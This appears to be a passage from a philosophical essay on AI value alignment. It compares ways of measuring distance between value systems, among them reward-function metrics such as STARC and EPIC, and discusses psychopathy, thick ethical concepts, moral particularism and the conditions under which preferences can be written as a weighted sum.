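Over asked what evidence would count against the claim that people dehumanize outsiders. If people see outsiders as less human, they should think outsiders have less spite and jealousy as well as less warmth, because these are all human traits. If they just dislike outsiders, they should think outsiders have more spite. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* supports the second account, at least for decisions about how to punish.

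Neither theory requires the killers to lack a concern that other people have. A man who lynches a neighbour he believes to be a rapist may care about justice, loyalty and the safety of his family, and Smith's perpetrators presumably love their children. These cases therefore look more like zero or negative inclusion weights than like omission. But an agent with every human concern and an inclusion weight of −1 for some group could still treat that group worse than a paperclip maximizer would, because the paperclip maximizer would have no reason to prolong anyone's pain.

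### Psychopathy

Psychopathy is a better candidate for a missing concern. It is a personality disorder whose signs include shallow emotions, little empathy or remorse, and a readiness to exploit others. If some psychopaths give no weight to anyone else's suffering, then some differences between human values are omissions. But psychopaths might instead fail to understand morality, or care about others a little and be easily distracted by what they want.

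Psychologists have tested moral understanding by asking whether an act would still be wrong if someone in charge allowed it. Children as young as three say that talking in class would then be acceptable, but hitting would not. In 1995, James Blair gave a version of this task to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. *Psychopaths and blame* describes how the psychopaths did not reliably draw the distinction and tended to say that both kinds of act would still be wrong. People who saw nothing wrong with hurting others would more naturally have said that both would be acceptable, so the psychopaths may have been trying to look reformed. In 2012, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl gave 109 prisoners a version designed to discourage such strategic answers, and total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners did.

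*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found a narrower difference. People with high and low psychopathy scores judged physical harm similarly, but the high scorers judged threatening someone with injury to be no worse than a neutral act. The high scorers might share the common concern about harm but leave out fear when they judge outcomes.

Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, gave 102 students dilemmas such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. Students with more psychopathic traits were more likely to say they would do it, but no more likely to call it acceptable. This suggests that they understood the moral question as others did but were less moved by the answer. In a study in *Beyond Trolleyology*, researchers asked some participants what they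 personally found acceptable and others what society would accept. The results complicate this interpretation, because they suggest that people with more psychopathic traits differ both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

The evidence fits a difference in motivation better than a general failure to understand right and wrong, but none of it shows that psychopaths give other people's welfare zero weight. High-scoring students are mostly not psychopaths, and a prisoner who says that hitting is wrong may be reporting a rule he does not care about. A researcher could learn more from the headstone test, by checking whether a psychopath would shift his foot slightly to avoid crushing a stranger's fingers when he had nothing to gain and believed that nobody would know.

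### From experiments to atrocities

Participants in these experiments moved sliders and imagined pinpricks, and Rai and colleagues paid each of their participants 25 cents. Over thinks the methods of experimental psychology are poorly suited to explaining extreme violence, and recommends counting both comparisons to animals and insults that apply only to humans in Nazi and Rwandan propaganda.

*Dehumanization and mass violence* measured how often Nazi propaganda from 1927 to 1945 described Jews as having thoughts and feelings. In the years before the Holocaust, the propaganda increasingly portrayed Jews as less capable of feeling. After the killing began, it attributed more planning and intention to them. The first trend fits the theory that dehumanization weakens sympathy, and the second fits Over's point that perpetrators fear and hate their victims as scheming human beings.

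Propaganda shows what its writers wanted readers to believe, which may differ from what the writers or readers believed. Rai and colleagues suggested that comparing Jews to rats did less to fuel Nazi officials' hatred than to reduce the German public's sympathy for the victims. If so, the experiments on violence for gain may be more informative about bystanders than about the most committed killers. They are even less informative about people who take part in a massacre because they are afraid to refuse, since a conscript who shoots prisoners to avoid being shot may still give their lives considerable weight.

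## How distance between value systems is measured

The sisters, their cousin and the three mine owners differ only in the numbers the weighted sum assigns to them. If value systems are points in a space, we can ask how far apart two of them are, and we may hope that an AI system close to human values is safer than one far away. Researchers have proposed several measures of this distance. Each discards some information, and most discard the information that distinguishes reweighting a concern from omitting or inventing one.

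### Three errors from one set of weights

Suppose a person has three concerns with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and three AI systems each get them wrong. The first system swaps the largest and smallest weights. The second drops the concern weighted 0.2 and scales up the other two so that the weights still sum to 1. The third gives a weight of 0.2 to a concern the person doesn't have and reduces each of the original weights by a fifth.

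The straight-line distance between two sets of weights is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. For the swapped weights this is √(0.3² + 0² + 0.3²), or 0.42. The table also gives the correlation between each system's weights and the true ones, first across the person's three concerns and then across all four.

| Error | Weights | Straight-line distance | Correlation, three concerns | Correlation, four concerns |
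|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0 | 0.42 | −0.93 | 0.31 |
| Omission | 0.625, 0.375, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Invention | 0.4, 0.24, 0.16, 0.2 | 0.23 | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The reweighting is the worst error by both measures, but neither shows what kind of error a system has made. A system with weights of 0.325, 0.475 and 0.2 keeps all three concerns and is exactly as far from the truth as the one that dropped a concern. How much harm each error does when a powerful system acts on it is a separate question.

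Correlation also depends heavily on the list of concerns. On the three-concern list, the system with an invented concern has a perfect correlation because its other weights keep their proportions. Adding a fourth concern that neither party holds raises the correlation for the swapped weights from −0.93 to 0.31, although nobody's values have changed. The high correlations that Schwartz and Bardi found between nations therefore describe agreement on the concerns in one list.

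Straight-line distance has a similar problem because it depends on the units used to score each concern. If the third concern is scored from 0 to 10 instead of from 0 to 1, its weight has to fall from 0.2 to 0.02 to leave every choice unchanged. When the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1, the distance to the system that omits this concern falls from 0.25 to 0.03.

### Comparing whole populations

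Measures built on national averages miss disagreement within a country. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, whose country scores originally came from surveys of IBM staff, gave Brazil 38 and Turkey 37 for individualism. The two countries have similar scores on most of his other dimensions too, but Brazilians vary more in their beliefs and values than Turks do.

To capture such differences, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, borrowed the fixation index from population genetics, where it measures how far two populations differ in their genes. They treated survey questions as locations in the genome and answers as gene variants. For each question, the index is

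F = (H_T − H_g) / H_T

H_T is the chance that two people drawn from the combined population give different answers, and H_g is the same chance for two people drawn from the same population. Suppose two countries are equally large, and a third of people in one and two thirds in the other say yes to a yes-or-no question. Then H_T is 1/2 and H_g is 4/9, so F is 0.11. F would be 0 if both countries split evenly, and 1 if everyone in one said yes and everyone in the other said no.

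The researchers averaged the index over questions from the World Values Survey, using answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries. The distance from the United States was 0.026 for Canada, 0.115 for Japan, 0.150 for China and 0.234 for Egypt. Two countries can be at similar distances from a third and still be far from each other. Sweden and Colombia are about equally far from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) and from China (0.186 and 0.182), but they are 0.261 from each other. Researchers have since used the same survey to compare language models with nations.

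The index detects differences in weight poorly. Because people in some societies give more extreme answers than people in others, Muthukrishna and colleagues merged "very important" with "rather important", and "not very important" with "not at all important". If everyone in one country called family very important and everyone in another called it rather important, the distance on that question would be zero. The second merger also hides omission, because it groups people who care a little with people who don't care at all.

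Averaging over many questions can also hide a large difference. Two countries that gave opposite answers to one question in a hundred, and identical patterns of answers to the rest, would be only 0.01 apart, less than half the distance between the United States and Canada.

The Wasserstein distance also compares whole distributions, but it accounts for how far apart the answers are. If we picture each country's answers as a pile of earth spread along the rating scale, the distance is the least work needed to turn one pile into the other, where work is the amount of earth multiplied by how far it moves.

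In the earlier example, 95% of people rate benevolence at 6 and 5% rate it at 0, for an average of 5.7. To match a population in which everyone rates it at 5.7, 95% of people have to move 0.3 points and 5% have to move 5.7, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.57. This distance reflects the minority without concern for others, but a population in which everyone chose 5.7 and one in which everyone chose 6.27 would also be 0.57 apart.

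A researcher has to decide in advance how much each change on the scale adds to the distance. Usually, a change from 1 to 0 counts as much as a change from 6 to 5, although only the first takes someone from caring a little to not caring. Counting the change from 1 to 0 more heavily would make the measure sensitive to omission, but the researcher would have to justify doing so on other grounds.

### One space that each person stretches

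These measures start from a list of questions or concerns. In 1970, J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang of Bell Labs published a way to instead infer the dimensions, and the weight each person gives them, from people's judgments of similarity. Before then, according to Willem Heiser's 2016 commentary for the Psychometric Society, researchers usually averaged everyone's judgments and treated individual differences as noise. One alternative was to sort people into groups and draw a separate map for each, without assuming the maps had anything in common.

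Carroll and Chang assumed that everyone uses the same dimensions but stretches or shrinks each one. For person i, the distance between things j and k is

d = √[wi1(xj1 − xk1)² + wi2(xj2 − xk2)² + …]

Each x is a position in the common space, and each w is how much the dimension matters to that person. A dimension with a weight of zero does not affect the distance. C. B. Horan had proposed this model earlier, in a paper published in 1969 after his death.

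The two care homes, for example, differ by 0.01 on safety and 0.3 on independence. The elder sister, who gives safety a weight of 0.7 and independence 0.3, sees them as 0.16 apart. The cousin, who puts all his weight on safety, sees them as only 0.01 apart, so they are nearly the same to him even though one locks people in their rooms.

This expresses reweighting exactly, with omission as the limiting case. It also gives some meaning to the claim that two people share a dimension. On an ordinary similarity map, a researcher can rotate the axes without changing any distance, so there is no reason to prefer one set. But when people stretch the space by different amounts, only certain axes fit everyone's judgments.

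The model handles invented concerns less well. The common space would need an extra dimension that everyone but one person weights at zero, and a researcher who sees a pattern in only one person's answers may reasonably take it for noise. Because everyone shares the positions x, the model also can't describe someone who scores the same concern by a different rule, such as the aliens who find a new shade of pixel exciting.

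Carroll and Chang applied the method to judgments about sounds and nations, not values. People can also notice a difference without caring about it. A locksmith, for example, might find the two homes very different but not mind which one his father lives in.

### Is similarity a distance at all?

A distance must be the same in both directions, and going directly from A to C can't be longer than going through B. In *Features of Similarity* (1977), the psychologist Amos Tversky showed that people's judgments of similarity break the first rule and argued that they cast doubt on the second. His participants judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea. He also observed that Jamaica was similar to Cuba because they are near each other, and Cuba was similar to the Soviet Union because of its politics, but Jamaica and the Soviet Union were hardly similar.

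Tversky proposed comparing lists of features instead:

similarity of a to b = θ × (features they share) − α × (features only a has) − β × (features only b has)

If α is larger than β, the features of the thing being compared count for more than those of the thing it is compared with, so the judgments are asymmetric. North Korea then seems close to China because participants know few facts about North Korea that aren't also true of China.

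If a is a human, b is an AI system and the features are concerns, the second term measures the concerns the AI omits and the third measures those it invents. Tversky's formula keeps the two separate until the final subtraction, whereas a single distance merges them. The formula handles reweighting less well, because it treats each feature as either present or absent.

These asymmetries come from human judgment, so they matter most to methods that rely on it. One is the geometric approach to ethics that the philosopher Martin Peterson set out in his 2017 book *The Ethics of Technology* and later proposed as a way to align autonomous systems with human values. Shrader-Frechette's review of the book describes the method. People rate how morally similar pairs of cases are, from 0 (fully similar) to 7 (not similar at all), and a researcher uses the ratings to place the cases in a space. Each of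 five principles (cost-benefit, precaution, sustainability, autonomy and fairness) has a paradigm case at the centre of the cases it covers, and a new case falls under the principle whose paradigm is nearest.

The method is attractive for AI because nobody has to write down a formula for the value of every outcome. Peterson tested it on several hundred philosophers and students, who compared cases and chose a principle for each.

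Shrader-Frechette objected that "morally similar" means nothing until someone specifies the respect in which cases are similar. One person may compare two cases by their risk of catastrophe and another by their fairness, so averaging their answers combines answers to different questions. Peterson doubted that people can make accurate comparisons along dimensions a researcher has chosen for them, and preferred to identify the dimensions afterwards. Carroll and Chang's model would help him a little, because it can estimate how much each person relied on each dimension. It would not help if the description of a case had already determined the answer. Shrader-Frechette pointed out that Peterson's description of greenhouse gas emissions mentioned only sustainability, and that most participants chose sustainability.

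Another reviewer, Lokhorst (2018), asked in *Martin Peterson* why there should be five principles, since four or six would divide the space into regions equally well. This is a serious weakness in a method for aligning AI, because a system that had lost the principle of fairness would still assign every case to the nearest remaining principle, and the geometry would not reveal the loss.

### Distance as a guarantee about behaviour

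Another approach is to call two value systems close if acting on one would lose little value by the other's standards. AI researchers do this for reward functions, the rules that score each step an AI system takes and so define its goal during training. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, explain why straight-line distance fails here. Doubling every reward, like doubling every weight, changes no preferences but can move the function a long way. Conversely, weights of 0.005, 0.003 and 0.002 are only 0.012 from the same weights with minus signs, though the two systems have opposite preferences.

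Two other changes are irrelevant. The first, potential shaping, adds reward for approaching certain states and subtracts it for leaving them, so that every course of action from a given starting point gains or loses the same total. The second moves reward between the possible results of one action without changing the expected reward, for example by giving 5 for either side of a fair coin instead of 10 for heads and nothing for tails.

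Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced an earlier measure, EPIC, in 2020. It removes the effects of shaping, then uses the correlation ρ between the two functions to compute the distance √((1 − ρ)/2). STARC removes the effects of both shaping and redistribution from each function, divides what remains by its size, and then measures the distance between the two results. This distance is zero exactly when both functions rank all possible policies, or ways of behaving, in the same order.

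Skalse and colleagues proved that this distance limits the damage. Suppose a system switches to a policy that the learned reward function rates at least as highly as the old one. By the true reward function, the loss is at most

U × (best possible total − worst possible total) × distance

where U is a constant for the environment. They also proved a matching lower bound, so that some such switch always costs at least a fixed fraction of the same amount. Any other measure with both guarantees must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

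They then compared 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. EPIC's distances had a correlation of 0.778 with the actual loss, compared with 0.856 for the equivalent version of STARC. The estimates were noisier in a simulated robot arm. A shaped copy of the true reward scored 0.90, although its real distance is zero. A version that also rewarded the arm for approaching a second, unwanted target scored 1.26, a random reward 1.38 and the exact opposite of the true reward 1.71. The order is right, but the score for the reward with this small invented goal was closer to the random reward's score than to the harmless copy's.

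A STARC distance applies to only one environment. If every care home in a town allowed its residents the same independence, the elder sister and the cousin would rank the homes identically, and the distance between them would be zero. If a new home opened and kept its doors locked, the distance would no longer be zero. Skalse and colleagues don't consider this a real limitation, since researchers can recompute the distance for any new environment, but researchers have to know which environment the system will operate in.

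### Fragility as sensitivity

Grace's 2019 post questioned whether small errors in an AI system's values would ruin the future. The alignment researcher John Wentworth commented that "small" has no meaning until somebody specifies how to measure distance. Two descriptions of human values might be close together in human concepts but far apart in a neural network's concepts, and nobody knows which distance matters.

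Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that machine learning is good at learning distances. Hand-written rules for recognizing images were fragile too, but learned ones work well, and richer data should bring a model's concept of a tree close to the human one. Wentworth accepted this for trees but not for values, since people can generally agree about what a tree is. He also thought a learned distance was of little use for safety unless someone could verify it, just as an engineer would not build the world's largest bridge because earlier bridges had stood. Shah claimed only to predict what would probably happen. He agreed that if a system's learned values were frozen while its abilities kept growing, the result could well be bad.

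Later work supports part of each position. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* analyses systems that infer what people want from what they do. It finds that such a system can get a person's values badly wrong if it ignores the concepts that person is using, but that inferring concepts and values together reduces the error.

In a review of the same discussion, Alex Turner argued that the participants were answering different questions. On his account, fragility is how much worse the outcome becomes after a certain kind of change to the values guiding it, given a certain process for turning values into outcomes. The same flawed values may be disastrous in a system that searches for the highest possible score but tolerable in one that settles for a good option. People who disagree about how suddenly AI systems will gain control can therefore disagree about fragility even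 if they agree about the distance between the value systems.

Wentworth answered that the distance can be separated from the process, which then determines which distance is relevant and which outcomes can be reached. He sketched a simple model in which value falls from its peak faster in some directions than in others. For example, the value of an outcome might be 1 − 10a² − 0.1b², where a and b are two kinds of departure from the best outcome. A departure of 0.3 in a lowers the value by 0.9, while the same departure in b lowers it by 0.009. Value is robust if circumstances allow outcomes to vary only in b, but fragile if they allow a to vary.

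Turner also cited a guarantee that if a learned reward is wrong by at most ε at every step, a system that optimizes it perfectly loses at most 2ε per step compared with the best plan. This is because the system can overrate its own plan by ε and underrate the best plan by ε. The guarantee depends on the largest error anywhere, including in situations that nobody has tested. Errors that are tiny on average can still be enormous in one situation, and a system that searches widely may find that situation.

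## Thick concepts and context-dependence as objections to dimensions of value

Two people can weight a concern differently only if they share it and each person's weight stays fixed from one case to the next. Some philosophers doubt that people with different outlooks can share a concern, and others doubt that weights stay fixed. If either doubt is justified, value systems do not have stable coordinates, and measuring the distance between two value systems may be a mistake.

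### Words that describe and judge

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the British philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts such as "cruel", "courageous" and "selfish" thick because they both describe an act and evaluate it. "Good" and "wrong" are thin because they evaluate an act but describe almost nothing about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, Williams held that thick concepts are both "action-guiding" and "guided by the world". Whether an act is selfish depends on the facts, and its selfishness often gives people a reason not to do it.

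Many thick concepts belong to a particular culture. "Chaste" serves a purpose only within a certain kind of sexual morality, and the Iranian term qeirat both describes and praises a way of guarding one's family.

Rokeach's list of values included courage and politeness, which are both thick concepts. In the weighted sum, two people can agree on v, how courageous an outcome is, but differ on w, how much courage matters. The dispute over thick concepts is about whether anyone can separate v from w.

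### Learning "cruel" from the outside

John McDowell argued in *Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following* (1981) that nobody can separate a thick concept into a neutral description and an attitude. His example was an unnamed virtue in a close-knit community, but the argument is easier to follow with "cruel". If the word meant a neutral description plus disapproval, an outsider who saw no point in the disapproval could learn the description alone and know which new acts the insiders would call cruel. McDowell thought this was impossible. Elstein and Hurka point out in *From Thick to Thin* (2009) that he did not think the outsider had to share the community's attitude, only to try to make sense of it.

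Hilary Putnam's examples help to show why the outsider can't define cruel acts simply as those that cause deep suffering. Surgeons caused terrible pain before anaesthesia, but they were not normally cruel. Someone who corrupts a gifted young person to stop them from fulfilling their talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. The outsider could add clauses about motives and wasted talent to the definition, but the next case might need another. It is hard to see how the outsider could choose the right clauses without asking what people have against cruelty.

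This does not prove that no description exists. Water was H2O long before anyone knew it, and cruel acts might also have something in common that no speaker can state. McDowell's argument therefore seems to need the stronger claim that the only similarities uniting all the acts that fall under an evaluative concept are themselves evaluative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this claim shapelessness.

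A computer model trained on thousands of acts that people called cruel might label new ones correctly. This would not refute McDowell, because the model might have learned what people object to rather than a neutral pattern. Its success also would not show that it opposed cruelty, because McDowell's argument is about what someone has to understand, not what they have to care about.

If McDowell is right, a person can omit a concern in two ways. They may understand cruelty but not care about it, as seems true of some psychopaths. Or they may be unable to understand the concern, and so have no reliable way to score outcomes on it.

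Thick concepts pose a bigger problem for reweighting. A farmer and a vegan may both rank cruelty as the worst vice but disagree about whether keeping hens in cages is cruel. A survey that asked them to rank vices would show only that they agree about cruelty. If cruelty has no neutral description, researchers cannot specify v first and then measure how much weight each person gives it.

### Ways to split a thick concept

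Elstein and Hurka accept that nobody can apply an interesting thick concept without making evaluations, but they think the concept can still be split into description and thin evaluation. In their view, McDowell refuted only the crudest kind of split, which adds a verdict to a complete description. They think that kind fits ethnic slurs but not virtues, and they propose two other kinds.

A thick concept can leave its description incomplete. Calling a distribution just means, roughly, that it is good because of some feature of how it distributes things, without specifying which feature. An egalitarian thinks the feature is equality, while someone else thinks it is reward in proportion to merit. They share the concept but disagree about what satisfies it.

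Atari and colleagues treated equality and proportionality as separate moral foundations. An egalitarian who sees no value in rewarding merit omits one of these concerns, but on Elstein and Hurka's analysis the same person has a view about a concern that everyone in the argument shares. It is hard to think of a fact about the egalitarian that would show which description is correct.

Elstein and Hurka's other proposal puts an evaluation inside the description. A courageous act is good because the person accepts harm, or the risk of it, for the sake of something good enough to outweigh the harm. The Spartans who died at Thermopylae to protect Greek civilization were courageous, but a man who resists a robber demanding "A nickel or your life" is foolhardy. Similarly, cruelty involves causing something bad out of desire for it or indifference to it. This definition covers the corrupted young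 person and excludes the surgeons. An outsider still has to learn what the community considers good and bad before applying these definitions, so McDowell's premise can be true even though the concepts can be separated into description and evaluation.

The proposal is awkward for a value space because it can make the score on one concern depend on the weights of others. Elstein and Hurka define nepotism as favoring one's children's happiness over strangers' more strongly than its value to a parent warrants. Suppose a father cares 20 times as much about his daughter's happiness as about a stranger's. Someone who thinks the right ratio is 10 to 1 will call him nepotistic, and someone who thinks it is 30 to 1 will not. They differ only in how much weight they think a child should get, but they would score him differently on nepotism.

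One solution is to leave nepotism, courage and cruelty off the list of dimensions and keep only the goods and evils that define them. This would preserve the distinction between reweighting and omission, but it would also mean that most entries in value lists made up largely of virtue words are not dimensions of value.

Simon Blackburn rejects the premise that Elstein and Hurka grant. He thinks most supposedly thick concepts are purely descriptive and have no fixed evaluation built in. "Frugal" is often a compliment, but not when it describes a host whose main job is to be hospitable. Blackburn also thinks moral criticism depends on separating description from attitude. When men call adult women "cute", he says, they respond with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance, and a critic must be able to identify the appearance without endorsing the response.

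Pekka Väyrynen argued in 2013 that words like "chaste" and "lewd" usually convey an evaluation that isn't part of their meaning. People who reject traditional sexual morality avoid saying "Isolde is chaste", but they are also reluctant to say that she isn't chaste or to ask whether she is. If the praise were part of what the sentence asserts, denying the sentence or turning it into a question should remove the praise. Speakers can also set the usual evaluation aside, as when someone complains that a carnival wasn't lewd and hopes it will be next year. Väyrynen proposes that speakers take the evaluation for granted because most people who use the word accept it.

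Some evidence, though, suggests that badness is part of the meaning of "selfish", since it sounds wrong to say that taking the last piece of cake is selfish but not bad in any way. Väyrynen can reply that people also find it hard to cancel background assumptions so directly. Brent Kyle has a different explanation for the reluctance to ask whether Isolde is chaste. Someone who sees nothing good in sexual restraint may think that nobody is chaste, and asking the question would treat her being chaste as a real possibility.

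If Väyrynen is right, a person can apply "lewd" correctly while giving lewdness a negative, positive or zero weight, as the weighted sum requires. But v would still be hard to write down, because on his view too, thick words rarely have neutral paraphrases. One reason is that what counts as generous, for example, may depend on whether the subject is money, time or affection.

### Pleasure in another's pain

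The philosopher Jonathan Dancy argued that even a feature like pleasure, which is much easier to identify than chastity, has no fixed weight. On his view, holism about reasons, a feature that counts in favour of one act may count against another or make no difference. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it at a party and a reason not to make it at a funeral.

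A Harvard University handout on Dancy's work gives his example of Little Joe, who squishes worms for fun in the rain. Pleasure is normally a reason to do something, but Dancy thinks Joe's pleasure is a reason against squishing worms.

Suppose another boy, whose father told him to clear the path, squishes an identical worm in the same way and feels nothing. Suppose also that the worm's welfare has a weight of 0.7 and the boy's pleasure has a weight of 0.3. Each worm's welfare scores −0.5, Joe's pleasure scores 0.4, and the other boy's pleasure scores 0. Joe's total is −0.35 + 0.12 = −0.23, and the other boy's is −0.35. Joe's delight therefore makes his act less bad under the weighted sum.

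Many people would say the pleasure makes the act worse. A weighted sum would match this judgment only if pleasure had a negative weight here, but pleasure needs a positive weight when Joe enjoys a swim.

A utilitarian could accept the original totals and argue that Joe's pleasure troubles us because a boy who likes hurting worms will probably hurt something else. We can test this explanation by imagining that Joe will never have another chance to hurt anything. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, holds that pleasure at someone else's pain is bad even if it has no effect on the sufferer. Joe's case gives people a reason to doubt that pleasure has a constant weight only if they reject the utilitarian's explanation and still think his enjoyment makes things worse.

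Holism would also limit the headstone test, which infers a weight from two options that differ on only one concern. The result would apply only to similar situations. A hiker who would not bother to lift the stone might still refuse to dance on the grave, so a weight of zero in one test would not show that she lacks respect for the dead. To show that she omits this concern completely, an observer would have to know that she gives it no weight in any situation. A negative weight would also be less remarkable, because most people would give pleasure a negative weight in some situations.

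Dancy's claim is about what is possible, so a feature could still count the same way in every case that actually arises. *Particularism and Moral Theory*, by Cullity and Holton, discusses a weaker view on which some features change direction and others never do. If that view is correct, the features that never change direction are better candidates for dimensions, although their weight might still vary.

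### The price of finer descriptions

The obvious reply to Dancy is that Joe's two pleasures are of different kinds. Hooker (2022) observes that many people think innocent pleasures add to a person's well-being and sadistic ones do not. We can split pleasure into two dimensions, with constant weights of 0.3 for innocent pleasure and −0.3 for malicious pleasure. Joe's total is now −0.35 − 0.12 = −0.47, which is worse than the other boy's, and the swim still counts as good.

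But two dimensions may not be enough. Pleasure in another's pain may count differently depending on whether the pain is real, whether the sufferer consented and whether it is deserved. For example, an audience laughs when a clown pretends to hit his thumb, a boxing fan enjoys a knockout that both fighters agreed to risk, and a widow is glad that her husband's murderer feels remorse.

Each yes-or-no condition doubles the number of kinds of pleasure, so ten conditions would produce 1,024 dimensions for pleasure alone. Far fewer numbers are needed if the conditions mostly act separately or in pairs. One basic weight, ten adjustments for single conditions and 45 for pairs make 56 numbers. Dancy's examples do not show how complicated the pattern is, and it is an empirical question whether 56 numbers would be enough for most people's judgments.

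Elstein and Hurka's idea of an evaluation inside a description suggests a simpler solution, a single added dimension for taking pleasure in something bad. It would cover worms, burning libraries and a rival's bankruptcy without listing them. But its score would depend on what the person counts as bad, so changing another weight could change the score, as with nepotism.

Most philosophers accept that two situations can't differ morally without differing in some other way. If they're right, a fine enough description can always distinguish situations that differ morally. But a list of complete situations, each with its own verdict, would be useless as a set of dimensions, because we couldn't use its weights to judge a situation that wasn't already on it. Philosophers on both sides of the debate over moral principles similarly reject such lists because they contain irrelevant details and explain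 nothing.

Particularists deny that morality rests on principles. Berker's *Particular Reasons* describes them as thinking that even 207 basic principles would not be enough. Richard Holton has defended a less drastic view, on which each moral truth has a principle that explains it but no finite set of principles explains them all. If he is right, anyone who builds an AI system's values from a finite list of principles will leave something out.

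In work that includes *Virtue and Reason* (1979), McDowell had instead used Wittgenstein's ideas about following rules to reach a related conclusion, that general principles cannot capture moral judgments. Elstein and Hurka point out that this argument would apply to "good" and "right" as much as to "courageous", so it gives no special reason to think that thick concepts can't be split.

Finer descriptions also change who counts as omitting a concern. Suppose a man values all pleasure equally, including Joe's. On a list with one dimension for pleasure, he may have the same weights as everyone else. If the list has a separate dimension for whether a pleasure is malicious, he gives that dimension a weight of zero.

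### Pins, people and tennis balls

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that there are many separate human values but no general formula for trading them off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin*, he considered values such as mercy and justice incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures their relative importance in the abstract. On a moderate interpretation, people can still choose sensibly between them in a particular case. It would then make sense to say that a judge has no concern for mercy, but not that she always gives it three-tenths of the weight.

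Berlin thought the number of human values is finite. In a passage reproduced in Shunya's *Berlin on Pluralism* (2007), he suggests "74, or perhaps 122, or 26". He adds that when another man pursues one of these values and he does not, he can still understand why the man pursues it. So on Berlin's view, one person may lack a value that another pursues, and neither need seem inhuman. The important boundary, which Berlin called the human horizon, is between values that other people can understand and values they can't.

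Berlin illustrated what lies beyond it by imagining a man who pushes pins into people because he enjoys piercing springy surfaces. The man neither enjoys nor notices their pain, and sees no difference between people and tennis balls. Another example is someone who worships wood simply because it is wood.

Suppose a kind person gives a stranger's welfare a weight of 0.6, the man with the pins gives it 0 and a sadist gives it −0.6. The sadist's weight is further from the kind person's, but he is easier to understand than the man with the pins, because he wants to cause pain and knows why his victim wants to avoid it. So a large difference in weight doesn't explain why the man is so hard to understand.

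Giving no weight to anyone else's welfare doesn't by itself make a person's values strange either. The mine owner who does this is familiar: he wants money, and could explain why his miners object to breathing dust. The pleasure of the man with the pins is not especially mysterious, since plenty of people like popping bubble wrap. He resembles a psychopath if he understands why people object to pain but doesn't care, and is more like an extreme version of McDowell's outsider if he cannot see what the objection could be.

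The worshipper of wood has an invented concern, much like the paperclip maximizer's. But if he thought a spirit lived in the wood, his behaviour would make sense even to people who had never worshipped anything. An observer should therefore rule out unfamiliar beliefs, like those behind the rule against widows eating fish, before deciding that someone has an unintelligible value.

Berlin gave no formula for locating the horizon. The encyclopedia compares his view of human nature to recognizing a human face, since faces vary enormously but we can usually tell a human one from a non-human one. The test therefore depends on the judge's imagination, so an observer may fail to understand a human value.

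Intelligibility is also a poor guide to danger. Berlin's horizon includes conduct that people understand and condemn, such as acts driven by a desire to dominate others. We can understand a tyrant who needs people to fear him, but he can't get what he wants from tennis balls, as the man with the pins can.

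## When values can be written as a sum of separate concerns

A weighted sum may misdescribe what two people want even if they share the same concerns and understand all of them. In a sum, each concern adds its own amount to the total, regardless of the others. Economists have worked out when a person's preferences fit this pattern.

### Trade-offs that ignore everything else

Suppose the two sisters have an aunt who cares about her brother's safety, his independence and the clarity of his mind. While he is lucid, she prefers his flat (0.5 on safety, 0.9 on independence) to the care home (0.9 and 0.3). If he became confused, she would prefer the home. The safety scores already include the risk that a confused man leaves the gas on, so her preference would change because she thinks independence is worth little to someone who can no longer make plans.

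No sum can describe the aunt. Let f be the amount that a score on each concern adds to her total. If her brother's clarity is 0.9, her choice of the flat means that

f_safety(0.5) + f_independence(0.9) + f_clarity(0.9) > f_safety(0.9) + f_independence(0.3) + f_clarity(0.9)

The clarity term is the same on both sides, so it cancels, and no other term depends on clarity. A sum that favours the flat when he is lucid must therefore also favour it when he is confused, whatever the weights or the rules for scoring each concern.

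A sum therefore requires separability, which decision theorists call preferential independence. For any group of concerns, the person's ranking of outcomes that differ only within that group must stay the same whatever the fixed levels of the other concerns.

Gérard Debreu proved the harder converse in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960). If at least three concerns affect a person's choices and every group of them is separable, then a sum with one term for each concern can rank all outcomes exactly as the person does. The theorem also assumes that the person can compare any two outcomes, ranks them consistently, and has preferences that don't jump when levels change slightly. Raiffa and Keeney (1975) developed such theory into procedures for practical decisions in *Decision Analysis with Multiple Conflicting Objectives, Preferences and Value Tradeoffs*.

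We can build the functions in the sum from the trades a person would accept. Suppose another relative would lower the father's safety from 0.9 to 0.85, but no lower, to raise his independence from 0.3 to 0.4. Starting from 0.85, she would go as low as 0.78 for the same rise in independence. The two drops in safety matter equally to her, since each exactly offsets the same gain. More trades of this kind divide the safety scale into steps of equal value. Because her preferences are separable, these steps are the same whether he is lucid or confused, while the aunt's would differ between the two states.

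With only two concerns, separability does not guarantee a sum, and the trades between them must also pass a consistency test. *Additive Utilities When Some Components Are Solvable And Others Are Not* shows that even three concerns may not be enough. For separability alone to guarantee a sum, at least three concerns must be "solvable", which roughly means that a person can adjust one finely enough to make up exactly for a change in another. A concern with only two levels, such as whether anyone is conscious at all, cannot be adjusted that finely.

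### Boredom as an interaction

Yudkowsky's imagined mind without boredom is the best-known example of a missing dimension of value, but boredom is hard to describe as a dimension. In *Organic Unities*, Heathwood (2013) asks how the value of a life relates to the value of its days, and says the simplest answer is to add up the value of the days. Boredom is a reason to doubt that answer, because it makes the value of one day depend on the days before it.

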